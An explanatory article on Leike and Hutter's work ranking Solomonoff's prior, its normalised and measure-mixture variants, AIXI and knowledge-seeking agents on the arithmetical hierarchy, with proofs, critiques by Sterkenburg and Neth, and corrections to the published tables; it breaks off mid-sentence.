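# Leike and Hutter on the computability of Solomonoff induction and knowledge-seeking agents

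## What does it mean for one uncomputable ideal to be harder than another?

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is a mathematical theory of how to predict the next item in a sequence without knowing what process produces it. It includes every explanation that a computer program can express and gives more weight to shorter programs. In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended the theory from prediction to action. His ideal agent, AIXI, weighs programs in the same way and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Both ideals are uncomputable, meaning that no program can calculate Solomonoff's probabilities exactly or reproduce AIXI's choices.

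Solomonoff induction and ideal knowledge-seeking agents were already known to be uncomputable when Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, asked how far from computable they are. Uncomputability comes in degrees. A program may be unable to give the exact value of a quantity but still produce estimates that converge to it. For other quantities, no program can do even that. Leike and Hutter used the arithmetical hierarchy, logicians' scale for these differences, to rank several versions of Solomonoff's theory and several ideal agents.

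### The prior M and what it guarantees

Solomonoff's theory needs a fixed programming language, and the usual choice is a universal monotone machine, U. It reads a program bit by bit from an input tape, in one direction only, and writes symbols one at a time to an output tape that it can never erase. It is universal because it can imitate every other machine of the same kind. Now feed U random bits from a fair coin. Solomonoff's prior, M, gives each finite string x the probability that the output begins with x:

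M(x) = ∑ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p whose output U(p) begins with x.

Here |p| is the length of p in bits, and 2^(−|p|) is the chance that |p| coin flips produce p. To equal the probability, the sum must count each program only up to the bit that completes x. Otherwise it would also count every longer input that starts with the same bits. A 10-bit program that prints zeros forever adds 1/1024 to the probability of every string of zeros, however long, while a 20-bit program that does the same adds about a millionth.

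In an ordinary probability assignment, the probability of x equals the probability of x followed by 0 plus the probability of x followed by 1. M satisfies only the inequality M(x) ≥ M(x0) + M(x1), because some programs print x and then compute forever without printing anything more. These programs count towards M(x) but not towards M(x0) or M(x1). The difference between the two sides is the probability that the string ends at x. A function that satisfies this inequality and gives the empty string at most 1 is a semimeasure. If both conditions hold with equality, it is a measure, which is an ordinary probability assignment.

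After the string x, the probability that y comes next is the ratio M(xy | x) = M(xy)/M(x). For any x, some program prints x, so M(x) is never zero and the ratio is always defined. Suppose that M(x) is 0.010, M(x0) is 0.008 and M(x1) is 0.001. The forecast is then 80% for a 0, 10% for a 1, and 10% for nothing further. A ratio of two numbers can be harder to approximate than either number alone.

M counts as an ideal because of what it can learn. Suppose the data come from a computable measure μ, meaning a random process whose probabilities a program can calculate. Then with probability 1, M's forecasts converge to the true probabilities. They converge quickly when measured by errors. If a predictor that knows μ makes E errors on average, M makes E plus something on the order of √E. For a deterministic sequence generated by a program p, Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement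 Learning*, puts the total number of errors at no more than about 1.4 times the length of p, so a pattern that takes 1,000 bits to describe leads to at most about 1,400 errors, however long the sequence runs. But the probability M gives the correct symbol in such a sequence approaches 1 more slowly than any rate a program could calculate.

M learns so widely because it can be written as a weighted sum of all the semimeasures that a program can approximate from below. Every computable μ is among them with some positive weight w, so M(x) is never less than w times μ(x). Suppose each predictor's score is the sum of −log of the probability it gave to each symbol that occurred. Then M's score exceeds μ's by at most −log w, a constant, however long the sequence grows. This bound holds for every sequence, not just on average. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, sets out this argument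 for mixtures of measures in general.

No computable predictor's forecasts converge on every computable sequence. Sterkenburg takes the proof from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by running the predictor at each step and writing down a symbol to which it gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor's forecasts never converge on it. A universal predictor must therefore be uncomputable, and the remaining question is how uncomputable it must be.

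AIXI extends the same idea to an agent that acts. In each round the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. AIXI replaces M with the universal mixture ξ, a weighted sum over all environments that respond to actions and that a program can approximate from below. Each environment ν has weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that describes it. AIXI takes the action with the highest expected sum of future rewards under ξ, usually giving later rewards less weight. The calculation alternates between picking the best action and averaging over the percepts that might follow. Theorists still use AIXI as a benchmark. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats it as the upper bound on a formal measure of intelligence, and describes the fact that neither AIXI nor the measure is computable as "the big crux".

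### A scale built from quantifiers

The arithmetical hierarchy sorts yes-or-no questions by their logical form. For example, a program p halts if there exists a number k such that p has halted after k steps. No single procedure can decide for every program whether it halts, but a computer can test any particular k by running p for k steps. Questions with one "there exists" in front of a computable test make up level Σ1. A computer can confirm a "yes" to such a question by trying k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, but if the answer is "no", this search never ends.

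Level Π1 holds the negations of Σ1 questions, such as whether p runs forever, meaning that for all k, p has not halted after k steps. A computer can confirm a "no" answer to these questions. A question in both Σ1 and Π1 is in Δ1, and a computer can answer it by searching for a "yes" and a "no" side by side until one search succeeds.

The program p prints infinitely many symbols if for every k there exists a number of steps i after which p has printed at least k symbols. This form, "for all, there exists", defines Π2. The negation is that p prints only finitely many symbols, meaning there exists a k such that for all i, p has printed fewer than k symbols after i steps. This form, "there exists, for all", defines Σ2. Δ2 contains the questions that can be stated in both forms. The pattern continues upwards, and two quantifiers of the same kind in a row count as one. Δ3, the highest level that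 the knowledge-seeking paper needs, contains the questions that can be stated both as "there exists, for all, there exists" and as "for all, there exists, for all". It includes every Σ2 and Π2 question, as well as questions that are in neither.

Question A is at least as hard as question B if a program can turn every instance of B into an instance of A with the same answer. A question is Σn-hard if it is at least as hard as every question in Σn, and Σn-complete if it also belongs to Σn.

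A theorem of the logician Emil Post translates quantifiers into machinery. Imagine a halting oracle, a device that reports correctly whether any given program ever stops. A computer with a halting oracle can confirm the "yes" answers to exactly the Σ2 questions, and so it can fully decide exactly the Δ2 questions. The case of the printing program shows how. For each k, ask the oracle whether the program "run p until it has printed k symbols" ever stops. A single "no" proves that p prints only finitely many. Deciding Δ3 questions takes a stronger oracle, one that answers halting questions about programs that themselves consult a halting oracle. (The 2015 paper states Post's theorem with an oracle for a "hard" set of the level below. Leike's thesis has "complete", which is the right condition, because a hard set may lie far above the level and would let the machine do too much.)

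### Guesses that settle

An ordinary computer with no oracle can still guess at the answer to an undecidable question, such as whether p halts, and revise its guess. It runs p and answers "does not halt" until p halts, then switches permanently to "halts". If p halts at step one million, the guesses are wrong for the first 999,999 steps and right from then on, and if p runs forever, they are right from the start. Either way, the answer changes at most once and ends up correct. But while the answer is "does not halt", there is no general way to tell whether it is final. Even after a billion steps, p may be about to halt, and a rule that calculated how long to wait would solve the halting problem.

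A function f is limit computable if some computable function φ(x, k) converges to f(x) as k grows. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses the same standard definition in a theory of agents that learn among other agents. Leike and Hutter compare φ to an anytime algorithm. One can stop it at any k and take a preliminary answer, which will be close to the true one if the program has run long enough, but there is no way to know how long is enough.

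A yes-or-no question is limit computable exactly when it is in Δ2. If a question is in Δ2, "yes" and "no" are each equivalent to a statement of the form "there exists an a such that for all b, a computable test holds". An algorithm can put the candidates for a, for both answers, into one list. At stage k, it finds the earliest candidate that no b up to k has refuted and guesses the answer that candidate supports. Every false candidate is eventually refuted, and only the correct answer has a true candidate, so the guess stops changing once all the false candidates ahead of the first true one have been refuted.

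This recipe doesn't work when the question is whether p prints infinitely many symbols. A program could guess "yes" whenever p prints a new symbol and "no" while it prints nothing, but if p prints at ever longer intervals, the guess never stops changing. The question is in Π2 but not in Δ2, so every guessing program fails on some p.

### From questions to numbers

The hierarchy classifies questions, but M(x) is a number, so Leike and Hutter assign a function f the level of the set of pairs (x, q), where x is a string and q is a fraction, for which f(x) is greater than q. If this set is Σ1, f is lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that only rise towards f(x). Once a guess passes q, f(x) is certain to be greater than q. M is lower semicomputable. If the set is Π1, they call f upper semicomputable, and the guesses only fall towards f(x). Level Δ1 corresponds to the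 computable functions and Δ2 to the limit-computable ones.

The case f(x) = q needs care, because guesses that approach q from below and never pass it look the same as guesses that are about to pass it. A summary table in the 2015 paper lists "f(x) > q" beside "f(x) < q" and gives them opposite levels, Σ1 and Π1 for a lower semicomputable f, although both are false when f(x) equals q. The table in Leike's thesis replaces "f(x) > q" with "f(x) ≥ q", which makes the two columns exact opposites, but the thesis's definition still uses the strict inequality.

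Both tables are wrong when f(x) = q. Let f(p) be 1 − 2^(−n), where n is the number of symbols that program p prints, and let it be 1 if p prints forever. As p runs, estimates of f(p) can only rise, so f is lower semicomputable. But f(p) < 1 exactly when p prints finitely many symbols, and f(p) ≥ 1 exactly when it prints infinitely many, and both questions are at the second level of the hierarchy. Pairing "f(x) > q" with "f(x) ≤ q" corrects the entry. For limit computability, the definition that uses the converging program φ is safer.

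### The condition on ideals

Leike and Hutter require an ideal model to be at least limit computable, which means it can be no higher than Δ2 on the scale. This is the highest level at which an ordinary Turing machine can approximate the model. Solomonoff induction and AIXI are meant to show how to solve learning in theory, and they argue that such solutions are useless if an ordinary Turing machine cannot approximate them. In *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), they apply the same test to any proposed "perfect agent" and hold that a model that fails it could not guide practical research.

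Limit computability is a lenient condition because it requires a program that converges on the ideal but no bound on the program's error at any given time. Leike concedes that the program for approximating AIXI is not practically feasible, and advises treating AIXI as an abstract description of strong AI that omits computational details, not as a plan for building one. The condition still excludes two of the four versions of Solomonoff's prior, and it excludes AIXI unless the agent may choose actions slightly worse than the best. Whether it is the right condition is disputed.

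The results appeared in four publications between 2015 and 2018. The AIXI paper, from the 2015 conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, ranks agents that maximise reward. The paper on Solomonoff induction and knowledge-seeking, from that year's conference on Algorithmic Learning Theory, proves the facts about M that the AIXI paper only quotes, uses the AIXI paper's lemma about optimal policies, and adds agents that seek information instead of reward. Leike's doctoral thesis, finished in November 2016 under Hutter's supervision, combines the two papers in a chapter on computability and replaces one complicated proof with a much shorter one by Sterkenburg. *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2018) brought the material together in the journal Theoretical Computer Science, with upper bounds on the difficulty of each ideal and matching lower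 bounds "in most cases".

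## How uncomputable is each version of Solomonoff's prior?

Solomonoff's prior M loses probability wherever a program prints a string and then prints nothing more. There are two ways to repair this loss, but a computer can approximate the result of only one of them in the limit.

### Two ways to repair the loss

Solomonoff's own repair, M_norm, rescales the forecast at every symbol. It gives the empty string probability 1, and for each string x and next symbol a it sets

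M_norm(xa) = M_norm(x) · M(xa) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

In the earlier example, M(x0) is 0.008, M(x1) is 0.001, and M leaves a 10% chance that nothing follows x. M_norm divides that 10% between 0 and 1 in proportion to their probabilities, so the forecast rises from 80% to about 89% for a 0 and from 10% to about 11% for a 1. The denominator, M(x0) + M(x1), is never larger than M(x), so M_norm never gives a string less probability than M does. M_norm is therefore, like M, at least a fixed positive fraction of every computable measure, and it predicts just as well.

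*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) gives a philosophical reason for such a repair. M breaks the axioms of probability, and a person whose degrees of belief break them will accept a series of bets that together lose money for certain. Alternatively, we can leave M unchanged and read it as an ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite strings together.

The other repair removes the programs that cause the loss. The measure mixture, M-bar, counts only programs that print forever:

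M-bar(x) = the limit, as n grows, of the sum of M(xy) over all strings y of length n.

A program that prints x, then 50 more symbols, then nothing contributes to this sum up to n = 50 and drops out at n = 51. In the example, suppose 0.002 of the 0.008 for x0 comes from programs that eventually stop printing, and all the other programs behind x0 and x1 print forever. Then M-bar(x0) is 0.006, M-bar(x1) is 0.001, and M-bar(x) is their sum, 0.007. The forecast for a 0 is now 6/7, or about 86%. We can work out M_norm by looking one symbol ahead, whereas M-bar depends on whether programs keep printing forever.

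M-bar loses no probability as strings grow, but its value for the empty string is the probability that the machine prints forever, which is less than 1. Dividing M-bar by this constant gives M-bar_norm, a proper measure. Forecasts are ratios of these values, so the constant cancels and M-bar and M-bar_norm make identical forecasts. Both also keep M's lower bound, because M(xy) is at least w times μ(xy) for every y, and summing over y gives the same bound for M-bar(x).

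All four versions can therefore learn any computable measure. Leike and Hutter placed them at these levels of the arithmetical hierarchy:

| Version | Probability of a string | Forecast after a string |
|---|---|---|
| M | Σ1, not Δ1 | Δ2, not Σ1 or Π1 |
| M_norm | Δ2, not Σ1 or Π1 | Δ2, not Σ1 or Π1 |
| M-bar | Π2, not Δ2 | Δ3, not Σ2 or Π2 |
| M-bar_norm | Δ3, not Σ2 or Π2 | Δ3, not Σ2 or Π2 |

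The bottom half of the table repeats the top half one level up in the arithmetical hierarchy, with Π in place of Σ. For M-bar and M-bar_norm, Leike and Hutter proved the "not" entries only for specially built universal machines.

### M, M_norm and their forecasts

We can approximate M(x) by running all programs in parallel, with one step of the first program, then two steps of the first two, and so on. When a program p finishes printing x, we add 2^(−|p|) to a running total. The total never falls and converges to M(x), so M is lower semicomputable.

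It is not computable, and the proof puts numbers on Putnam's construction. If a program could compute M, that construction would yield a computable sequence z in which every symbol is the one with the lower forecast, so M gives the first t symbols of z at most 2^(−t). But some program of length ℓ prints z, and M gives every initial stretch of z at least 2^(−ℓ). At t = ℓ + 1 the two bounds contradict each other. (Strictly, a program that computes M to within some error cannot always tell which of two nearly equal forecasts is lower. Forecasts accurate to 0.1 are good enough. The symbol with the lower estimate then has a probability of at most 0.6, and 0.6^t also falls below 2^(−ℓ) in the end.)

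The same argument shows that M_norm is not computable. M_norm also lacks the rising estimates that M has. Its values for all strings of length n add up to exactly 1, so for any string x of that length, rising lower bounds for all the others would give a falling upper bound for x. A program could then compute M_norm(x) to any accuracy from the bounds on both sides, contradicting the fact that M_norm is not computable. Falling estimates would lead to the same contradiction. The argument doesn't apply to M because some of its probability has gone to strings that ended before length n, and lower bounds for the strings of length n don't determine how much. M_norm is still limit computable, since it is built from M by multiplying and dividing positive numbers.

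Prediction uses the ratio M(xy)/M(x), and division removes the one-sided guarantee here too, so the estimates can rise or fall. If the estimates of M(x) and M(x0) at some stage are 0.005 and 0.004, the estimated probability that the next bit is 0 is 80%. If more programs then finish printing x and raise the estimate of M(x) to 0.008, that probability drops to 50%. It rises again if those programs go on to print a 0. The ratio still converges because M(x) is positive, so the forecast is limit computable.

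No program can produce estimates of M's forecasts that only rise towards the true values, and Sterkenburg has a short proof of this. If such a program existed, we could use it to build a sequence as follows. We search in parallel through runs of ones of every length until the rising estimates confirm that, after one of these runs, M gives a further 1 a probability above one half. The search must succeed, because the endless sequence of ones is computable and M's forecasts converge on it. We write down that run, then a 0. We then search for a further run of ones after which M again gives a 1 more than one half, add that run and another 0, and repeat. Every search ends, so the whole sequence is computable and M's forecasts must converge on it. But this contradicts the construction, in which M gives the correct symbol less than one half at each of the infinitely many zeros.

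This proof needs only rising estimates, because its search only has to detect when a condition holds. Leike and Hutter's original argument was longer and relied on an earlier theorem that in some sequences every even-numbered bit copies the bit before it, yet M's probability for the copied bit does not converge to 1. Falling estimates of the forecast are impossible because the forecast for x after the empty string is M(x), and falling estimates of M(x), combined with the rising ones, would make M computable.

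### What it costs to exclude programs that stop printing

Whether a program prints forever is a Π2 question, and M-bar is hard to compute for the same reason. For a fixed n, a computer can approximate the sum of M(xy) over strings y of length n from below, and as n grows these sums fall towards M-bar(x). So M-bar(x) is at least q exactly when, for every length n and every fraction r below q, there is a stage k at which the estimated sum exceeds r. This has the form "for all, there exists", which is Π2. (The formula in the 2015 paper omits r and is meant to express M-bar(x) > q. It fails if the sums fall towards q and never reach it.) A computer with a halting oracle can calculate each sum to any desired accuracy, and so can produce estimates that only fall towards M-bar(x).

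To show that M-bar can be this hard to compute, Leike and Hutter built a universal machine, U', whose M-bar encodes which numbers belong to a set A that is in Π2 but not in Δ2. Because A is in Π2, there is a computable test S such that n is in A exactly when, for every k, some i passes S(n, k, i). For each n, the program p_n first prints 1^(n+1)0, which is n + 1 ones followed by a zero. It then looks for an i that passes the test for k = 0. If it finds one, it prints a 0 and moves on to k = 1, and so on. If some k has no such i, the search never ends and p_n prints nothing more. So p_n prints forever exactly when n is in A. For instance, if A is the set of programs that print infinitely many symbols, p_n can print a 0 whenever program number n prints a symbol.

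The machine U' treats its input as follows, where U is any universal machine:

- After the input 1^(n+1)0, it runs p_n.
- After 00, it runs U on the rest of the input.
- After 01, it runs U on the rest and swaps every 0 and 1 in the output.

U' is universal because it contains U. Now compare M-bar for two mirror-image strings, 1^(n+1)0 and 0^(n+1)1. The contribution of U to either string is unknown, but the swapped copy makes it the same for both, since whatever U adds to one string through 00 it adds to the other through 01. The only remaining contribution comes from p_n, whose output begins with 1^(n+1)0. Its input is n + 2 bits long, so random bits select it with probability 2^(−(n+2)), and M-bar counts it only if it prints forever. Therefore

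M-bar(1^(n+1)0) − M-bar(0^(n+1)1) = 2^(−(n+2)) if n is in A, and 0 if it is not.

For n = 3 the strings are 11110 and 00001, and their M-bar values differ either by 1/32 or not at all. If some program φ produced guesses that converged to M-bar, one could guess "n is in A" whenever

φ(1^(n+1)0, k) − φ(0^(n+1)1, k) > 2^(−(n+3)).

The threshold lies halfway between the two possible limits, so this guess would eventually settle on the right answer for every n. That would put A in Δ2, contrary to the choice of A. (The last line of the printed proof subtracts the two terms in the opposite order, which makes the difference negative or zero and the condition false for every n in A.)

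For M-bar_norm, dividing by a constant smaller than 1 widens the gap, so the same test shows that M-bar_norm on U' is not limit computable either. Because M-bar_norm is also a measure, the argument about M_norm applies to it one level up. If a halting oracle let us compute rising or falling estimates of M-bar_norm, it would also let us compute the exact values, making M-bar_norm limit computable. M-bar_norm is therefore in neither Σ2 nor Π2, which leaves Δ3.

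### Does this hold for every universal machine?

The machine U' is artificial because half of its random inputs begin with a 1 and go to the programs p_n. Leike and Hutter left open whether the lower bounds for M-bar and M-bar_norm hold for every universal machine, but expected that they do.

M-bar is not limit computable on any universal monotone machine. Its value for the empty string is the probability that the machine prints forever. Barmpalias, Cenzer and Porter (2016), in *Random numbers as probabilities of machine behaviour*, proved that for every universal monotone machine this probability is random relative to the halting problem. That is, even a computer with a halting oracle cannot compress the number's first n binary digits by more than a fixed amount, however large n is. If M-bar were limit computable, this probability would be too, and one fixed program with a halting oracle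 could print its first n digits given n. Writing down n takes only on the order of log n bits, so the digits would be far more compressible than the theorem allows.

"Universal" here means that for every monotone machine there is a fixed prefix after which U behaves exactly like that machine. This definition matters because some machines meet only a weaker condition, that their descriptions are within a constant of the shortest possible length. For ordinary halting programs, Barmpalias and colleagues mention a machine of this weaker kind whose halting probability is rational.

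An older theorem, from Becher, Daicz and Chaitin's *A Highly Random Number*, helps explain where the randomness comes from. It concerns the probability that a universal machine prints only finitely many symbols. The proof uses a program that simulates a computer with a halting oracle. At stage t, the program answers each oracle question by running the program asked about for t steps, and it prints a symbol whenever the simulated computation runs for longer than before. If the real oracle computation halts, the simulation eventually has all the answers it needs and the printing stops. Otherwise, the printing goes on forever. The probability of finite output therefore includes the halting probability of a machine with a halting oracle. But Becher and colleagues allow a program to read only finitely many input bits, whereas the machine that defines M may read random bits forever. Becher and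 Grigorieff (2005) distinguish the probabilities of finite output in these two cases, and only the 2016 theorem concerns the one needed for M-bar.

Neither theorem settles the question for M-bar_norm. Its value is 1 for the empty string by definition, and a ratio of two M-bar values for any other string. Even if both values are very hard to approximate, their ratio may not be. Since M-bar and M-bar_norm make the same forecasts, the theorems also leave open whether M-bar's forecasts are beyond limit computation on every universal machine.

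### What is a convergent approximation good for?

Leike and Hutter conclude that M and M_norm can be approximated for prediction, but the two versions of the measure mixture cannot. Two philosophers have questioned how much the result for M and M_norm matters.

Sterkenburg considers how someone would use a predictor that is only limit computable. The user needs a forecast before the next symbol arrives, so they must decide when to stop improving the estimate. If a program can make that decision, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction yields a computable sequence on which it fails. This holds even if the user spends a billion steps on each symbol, or lets the number of steps grow as fast as any computable function of the sequence's length. If no program can make the decision, there is little point in claiming that M is within reach of computers.

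Sterkenburg shows that there is also no best predictor if every limit-computable predictor counts as a possible method, because the diagonal argument works again with a halting oracle, and likewise at every higher level. M does not avoid the problem, even though it belongs to the class of semimeasures that it covers, because its forecasts lie a level higher.

Neth argues that nobody can use two standard defences of Solomonoff's theory at once. The first is a reply to the complaint that M depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine. Any two priors built from different universal machines each give every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability the other gives it, so their forecasts converge with probability 1 as data accumulate (Neth assumes normalised priors here). The second is a reply to the complaint that M is uncomputable, and it appeals to computable approximations.

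The reason is again Putnam's theorem, in the form that every computable probability measure gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two computable approximations may give zero to different sequences, so they are not guaranteed ever to agree. For example, suppose one measure treats every bit as a fair coin flip and another is certain of endless zeros. After a million zeros, the first still gives the next 0 a probability of one half, and the second gives it 1. Neth also cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if one prior gives positive probability to something another rules out, it also gives positive probability to the same evidence driving the two towards maximal disagreement. Proponents could accept only approximations that rule out the same things, but they would then exclude some computable patterns before seeing any data, and M was designed to exclude none.

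A defender can answer that M remains the true prior and that the approximation is just a tool for reporting its values. Neth grants that this would work if anyone could adopt M as a prior, but doubts that a physical agent can hold a prior it cannot compute. Neth says less about limit computability itself than Sterkenburg does. Neth observes that it is hard to see what a sensible approximation would be when successive guesses need not improve, then sets the problem aside because the dilemma arises for any computable substitute.

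Sterkenburg also thinks that advice to approximate M gives almost no guidance. Any computable predictor counts as an approximation of M under some choice of universal machine and time limit. If computability is not required, Sterkenburg sees no reason to prefer M to a mixture of all computable measures, which is simpler and loses no probability.

Leike and Hutter have a partial reply. They wrote that an ideal must "at least" be limit computable, which makes the condition necessary but not sufficient, so a limit-computable prior that nobody can use does not refute it. The criticism does weaken their appeal to practical use, because an estimate whose error is unknown is of little use in practice, and M is no better than M-bar in this respect. The two still differ in principle, since a single program, given enough time, gets as close as one likes to M's forecast after any string, and on U' no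 program does this for M-bar.

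## How hard is it to choose the best action, for reward or for knowledge?

A predictor only has to calculate a number, but an agent must also compare numbers, one for each available action, and comparing them can be harder than calculating them. Leike and Hutter proved a rule about this added difficulty that applies to both reward-seeking and knowledge-seeking agents.

A policy gives an action for every history, the sequence of past actions and percepts. The optimal value of an action is the total reward or knowledge the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. If the optimal values are Δn, then some optimal policy is Δ(n+1), and for every ε > 0 some ε-optimal policy is Δn.

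### Why ties are hard

Suppose a program can calculate the values of two actions to any accuracy. If the values are 0.731 and 0.732, the program soon finds the better action. If they are exactly equal, either action would do, but the program can't establish that it may stop comparing, because no finite amount of calculation can rule out a very small difference.

Leike and Hutter's proof breaks ties between actions with a fixed order of preference. The policy picks action a exactly when a's value is strictly greater than that of every action ahead of it in the order and at least equal to that of every action behind it. When the values are Δn, the "strictly greater" condition is Σn and the "at least equal" condition is Πn, so a policy that depends on both is Δ(n+1). Even for an agent that knows its environment and can calculate every probability in it, the rule therefore guarantees only a limit-computable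 optimal policy.

The extra level is unnecessary if the agent may choose any action whose value is within 0.1 of the best. Suppose the values are limit computable, so a program can compute estimates that converge to them. The program keeps its current choice until another action's estimate is more than 0.05 higher, then switches to the action with the highest estimate. Without this threshold, it might switch forever between two equally good actions, because the order of their estimates can keep changing. Once every estimate stays within 0.0125 of its limit, the program switches at most once more, and the value of its final choice is within 0.05 of the best.

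The published proof bounds only the loss from a single choice, but ε-optimality concerns the agent's whole future, and a small loss can recur at every step. Shrinking the tolerance over time fixes this. If the agent accepts a loss of at most ε/4 at the first step, ε/8 at the second, and so on, the total stays below ε.

### Does a reward count if the world then ends?

AIXI's place in the hierarchy depends on how its value function treats histories that stop. The universal mixture ξ loses probability just as M does, here because some environments stop returning percepts. Leike and Hutter speak informally of the environment ending. In the formulas below, r_k is the reward at step k, between 0 and 1, and γ(k) is the weight that discounting gives it. The weights have a finite sum. ν(history) is the probability that environment ν returns the percepts in that history when the agent follows its policy.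 Leaving out a scaling factor, the two definitions are:

Recursive value = ∑ over steps k, ∑ over histories of length k, of γ(k) · r_k · ν(history)

Iterative value = the limit, as m grows, of ∑ over histories of length m, of ν(history) · (γ(1)r_1 + … + γ(m)r_m)

The recursive value multiplies each reward by the probability that the agent gets far enough to receive it. The iterative value multiplies all the rewards in a history by the probability that the history lasts until step m, and then lets m grow without limit. A history that ends therefore contributes nothing, not even the rewards that the agent has already received. (In the AIXI paper V stands for the iterative value and W for the recursive one, while Leike's thesis reverses the letters.)

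Leike and Hutter show the difference between recursive and iterative value with a choice between two actions. Action α gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. Action β gives a reward of 0.01, and the environment continues forever with no further reward. Ignoring the discount on the first step, the recursive values are 1 for α and 0.01 for β, and the iterative values are 0 and 0.01. An agent that maximises iterative value therefore picks β and gives up 99% of the available reward. It would still pick β if the reward for β were smaller, as long as it was positive.

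Hutter's 2005 definition of AIXI with an infinite horizon used the iterative value, a natural adaptation of the search that game-playing programs use. The iterative value causes problems only when environments can end. In their 2018 journal article, Leike and Hutter rewrote their results in terms of the recursive value, which they call "arguably the correct one".

The recursive value still penalises danger, because the agent gets no more rewards once the environment ends. In an example from *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025), a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky action gives a reward of 2 half the time and otherwise ends the environment with no reward. With discount weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always playing safe has a recursive value of 1, and always taking the risk has a recursive value of 2/3. The iterative value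 of always taking the risk would be 0, since the environment is certain to end eventually.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that lost probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. They find it just as natural to interpret lost probability as ignorance about what comes next, and they show that the recursive value fits this interpretation too. The recursive value equals a Choquet integral, a kind of average for probabilities that do not add up to 1, which assigns the lost probability to the worst possible continuation. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation gives no further reward, so it has the same value as death. Under the death interpretation, it matters where zero lies on the reward scale. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work in which agents with only negative rewards try to die.

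The recursive value is also easier to compute. Rewards are never negative, so a longer horizon can only increase their sum, and a program can approximate it from below. The value after a given history is a ratio, like M's forecasts, so it is limit computable. By the rule, AIXI has a Δ3 optimal policy and limit-computable ε-optimal policies. In the iterative value, a longer horizon adds rewards but removes histories that have ended, so the total can rise or fall. The limit over m adds a quantifier, and the value is Π2. Leike and Hutter point out that M-bar is hard to compute for the same reason, since it also excludes sequences that end. With a finite lifetime there is no limit over m, so the iterative value is limit computable as well.

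| Agent | Optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that knows its computable environment | Δ2 | Δ1 |
| AIXI, recursive value | Δ3, Σ1-hard | Δ2, Σ1-hard |
| AIXI, iterative value, finite lifetime | Δ3, Σ1-hard | Δ2, Σ1-hard |
| AIXI, iterative value, infinite horizon | Δ4, Π2-hard | Δ3, Π2-hard |

The Δ entries hold for every universal machine. Leike and Hutter proved the hardness entries only for specially built machines, and only for some values of ε.

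### In what sense is AIXI not limit computable?

Leike and Hutter state in the abstracts of both the AIXI paper and the 2018 article that AIXI is not limit computable. They proved this for the iterative value with an infinite horizon, using one specially built universal machine.

The machine gives a weight of 1/2 to a special environment and 1/8 to the original mixture ξ. The special environment behaves like ξ until the agent has observed n ones followed by a zero. Action α then gives a reward of 1/2 at every step. Action β gives a reward of 1 at every step, but before giving reward t the environment must find a k that passes a computable test S(n, t, k). If one of these searches never succeeds, the agent receives no further percepts. Under the iterative value, β's rewards count only if such a k exists for every t, and whether this holds is a Π2 question. The better action's value is higher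 by at least 1/8, so every policy within 1/9 of the optimum must choose it. For a suitable test, no limit-computable policy can do so for every n, so no limit-computable policy is within 1/9 of the optimum.

The construction fails under the recursive value because β's rewards count even if a later search never succeeds. Leike and Hutter therefore use a simpler environment, in which β gives reward forever after one successful search. Whether that search succeeds is a Σ1 question, so a program can compute the answer in the limit. The recursive version of AIXI has a Σ1-hard lower bound and a Δ3 upper bound. Both are consistent with a limit-computable optimal policy. The sentence in the 2018 abstract is true of the iterative value, which the article treats separately, but the article's main table does not establish it for the recursive value.

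Leike and Hutter do have a Π2 lower bound for the recursive value, but it is for an agent that knows its environment, and it depends on how the agent breaks ties. In that environment, β surely pays 1 at every step after the agent has seen n ones and a zero, and α pays equally well exactly when the answer to a Π2 question about n is yes. An agent that favours α in ties therefore reveals the answer. But β is never worse than α, so a policy that always takes β is also optimal, and it is trivial to compute. The theorem shows that one particular optimal policy is hard, not that all of them are. (The Σ3 lower bound for the iterative value in a known environment has the same limitation.)

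No optimal policy for AIXI is computable, whichever universal machine is used. The proof reuses Putnam's construction, with actions in place of symbols. Suppose a program could compute an optimal policy. Then there is a computable environment that runs the program, gives reward 0 as long as the agent follows the program's policy, and gives reward 1 forever once the agent deviates. As AIXI follows the policy in this environment, it learns to predict the resulting rewards, so the value it expects from continuing falls towards 0. But the environment keeps at least its original weight w in AIXI's mixture, because it has predicted every percept correctly, so the expected value of deviating is always at least w. Eventually deviating is better than continuing, which contradicts the assumption that the policy is optimal.

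### Two agents that seek knowledge

AIXI learns the value of its own policy, but it may not learn what would have followed from actions it never takes. This limitation led to agents whose only goal is to explore. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposes one that receives no rewards, needs no teacher, and aims to explore its world completely and in the best possible way.

This is the entropy-seeking agent. Let h be the history so far and e a sequence of percepts from now to the horizon m, with the policy choosing the actions. In Leike and Hutter's version the agent maximises

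−∑ ξ_norm(e | h) · log2 ξ_norm(e | h), summed over all e.

Here ξ_norm is ξ rescaled symbol by symbol, just as M is rescaled to get M_norm. The sum is the entropy of the future percepts, which is how surprised the agent expects to be, in bits. A percept sequence to which the agent assigns probability 1/8 gives three bits of surprise if it occurs.

Surprise is a good guide to knowledge only in a deterministic environment, where anything that surprises the agent is something it did not know. A random source keeps surprising an agent even after the agent has learned all it can about it. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau said that the 2011 agent might stare at a detuned television forever.

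To solve this problem, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, defined the information-seeking agent. It maximises

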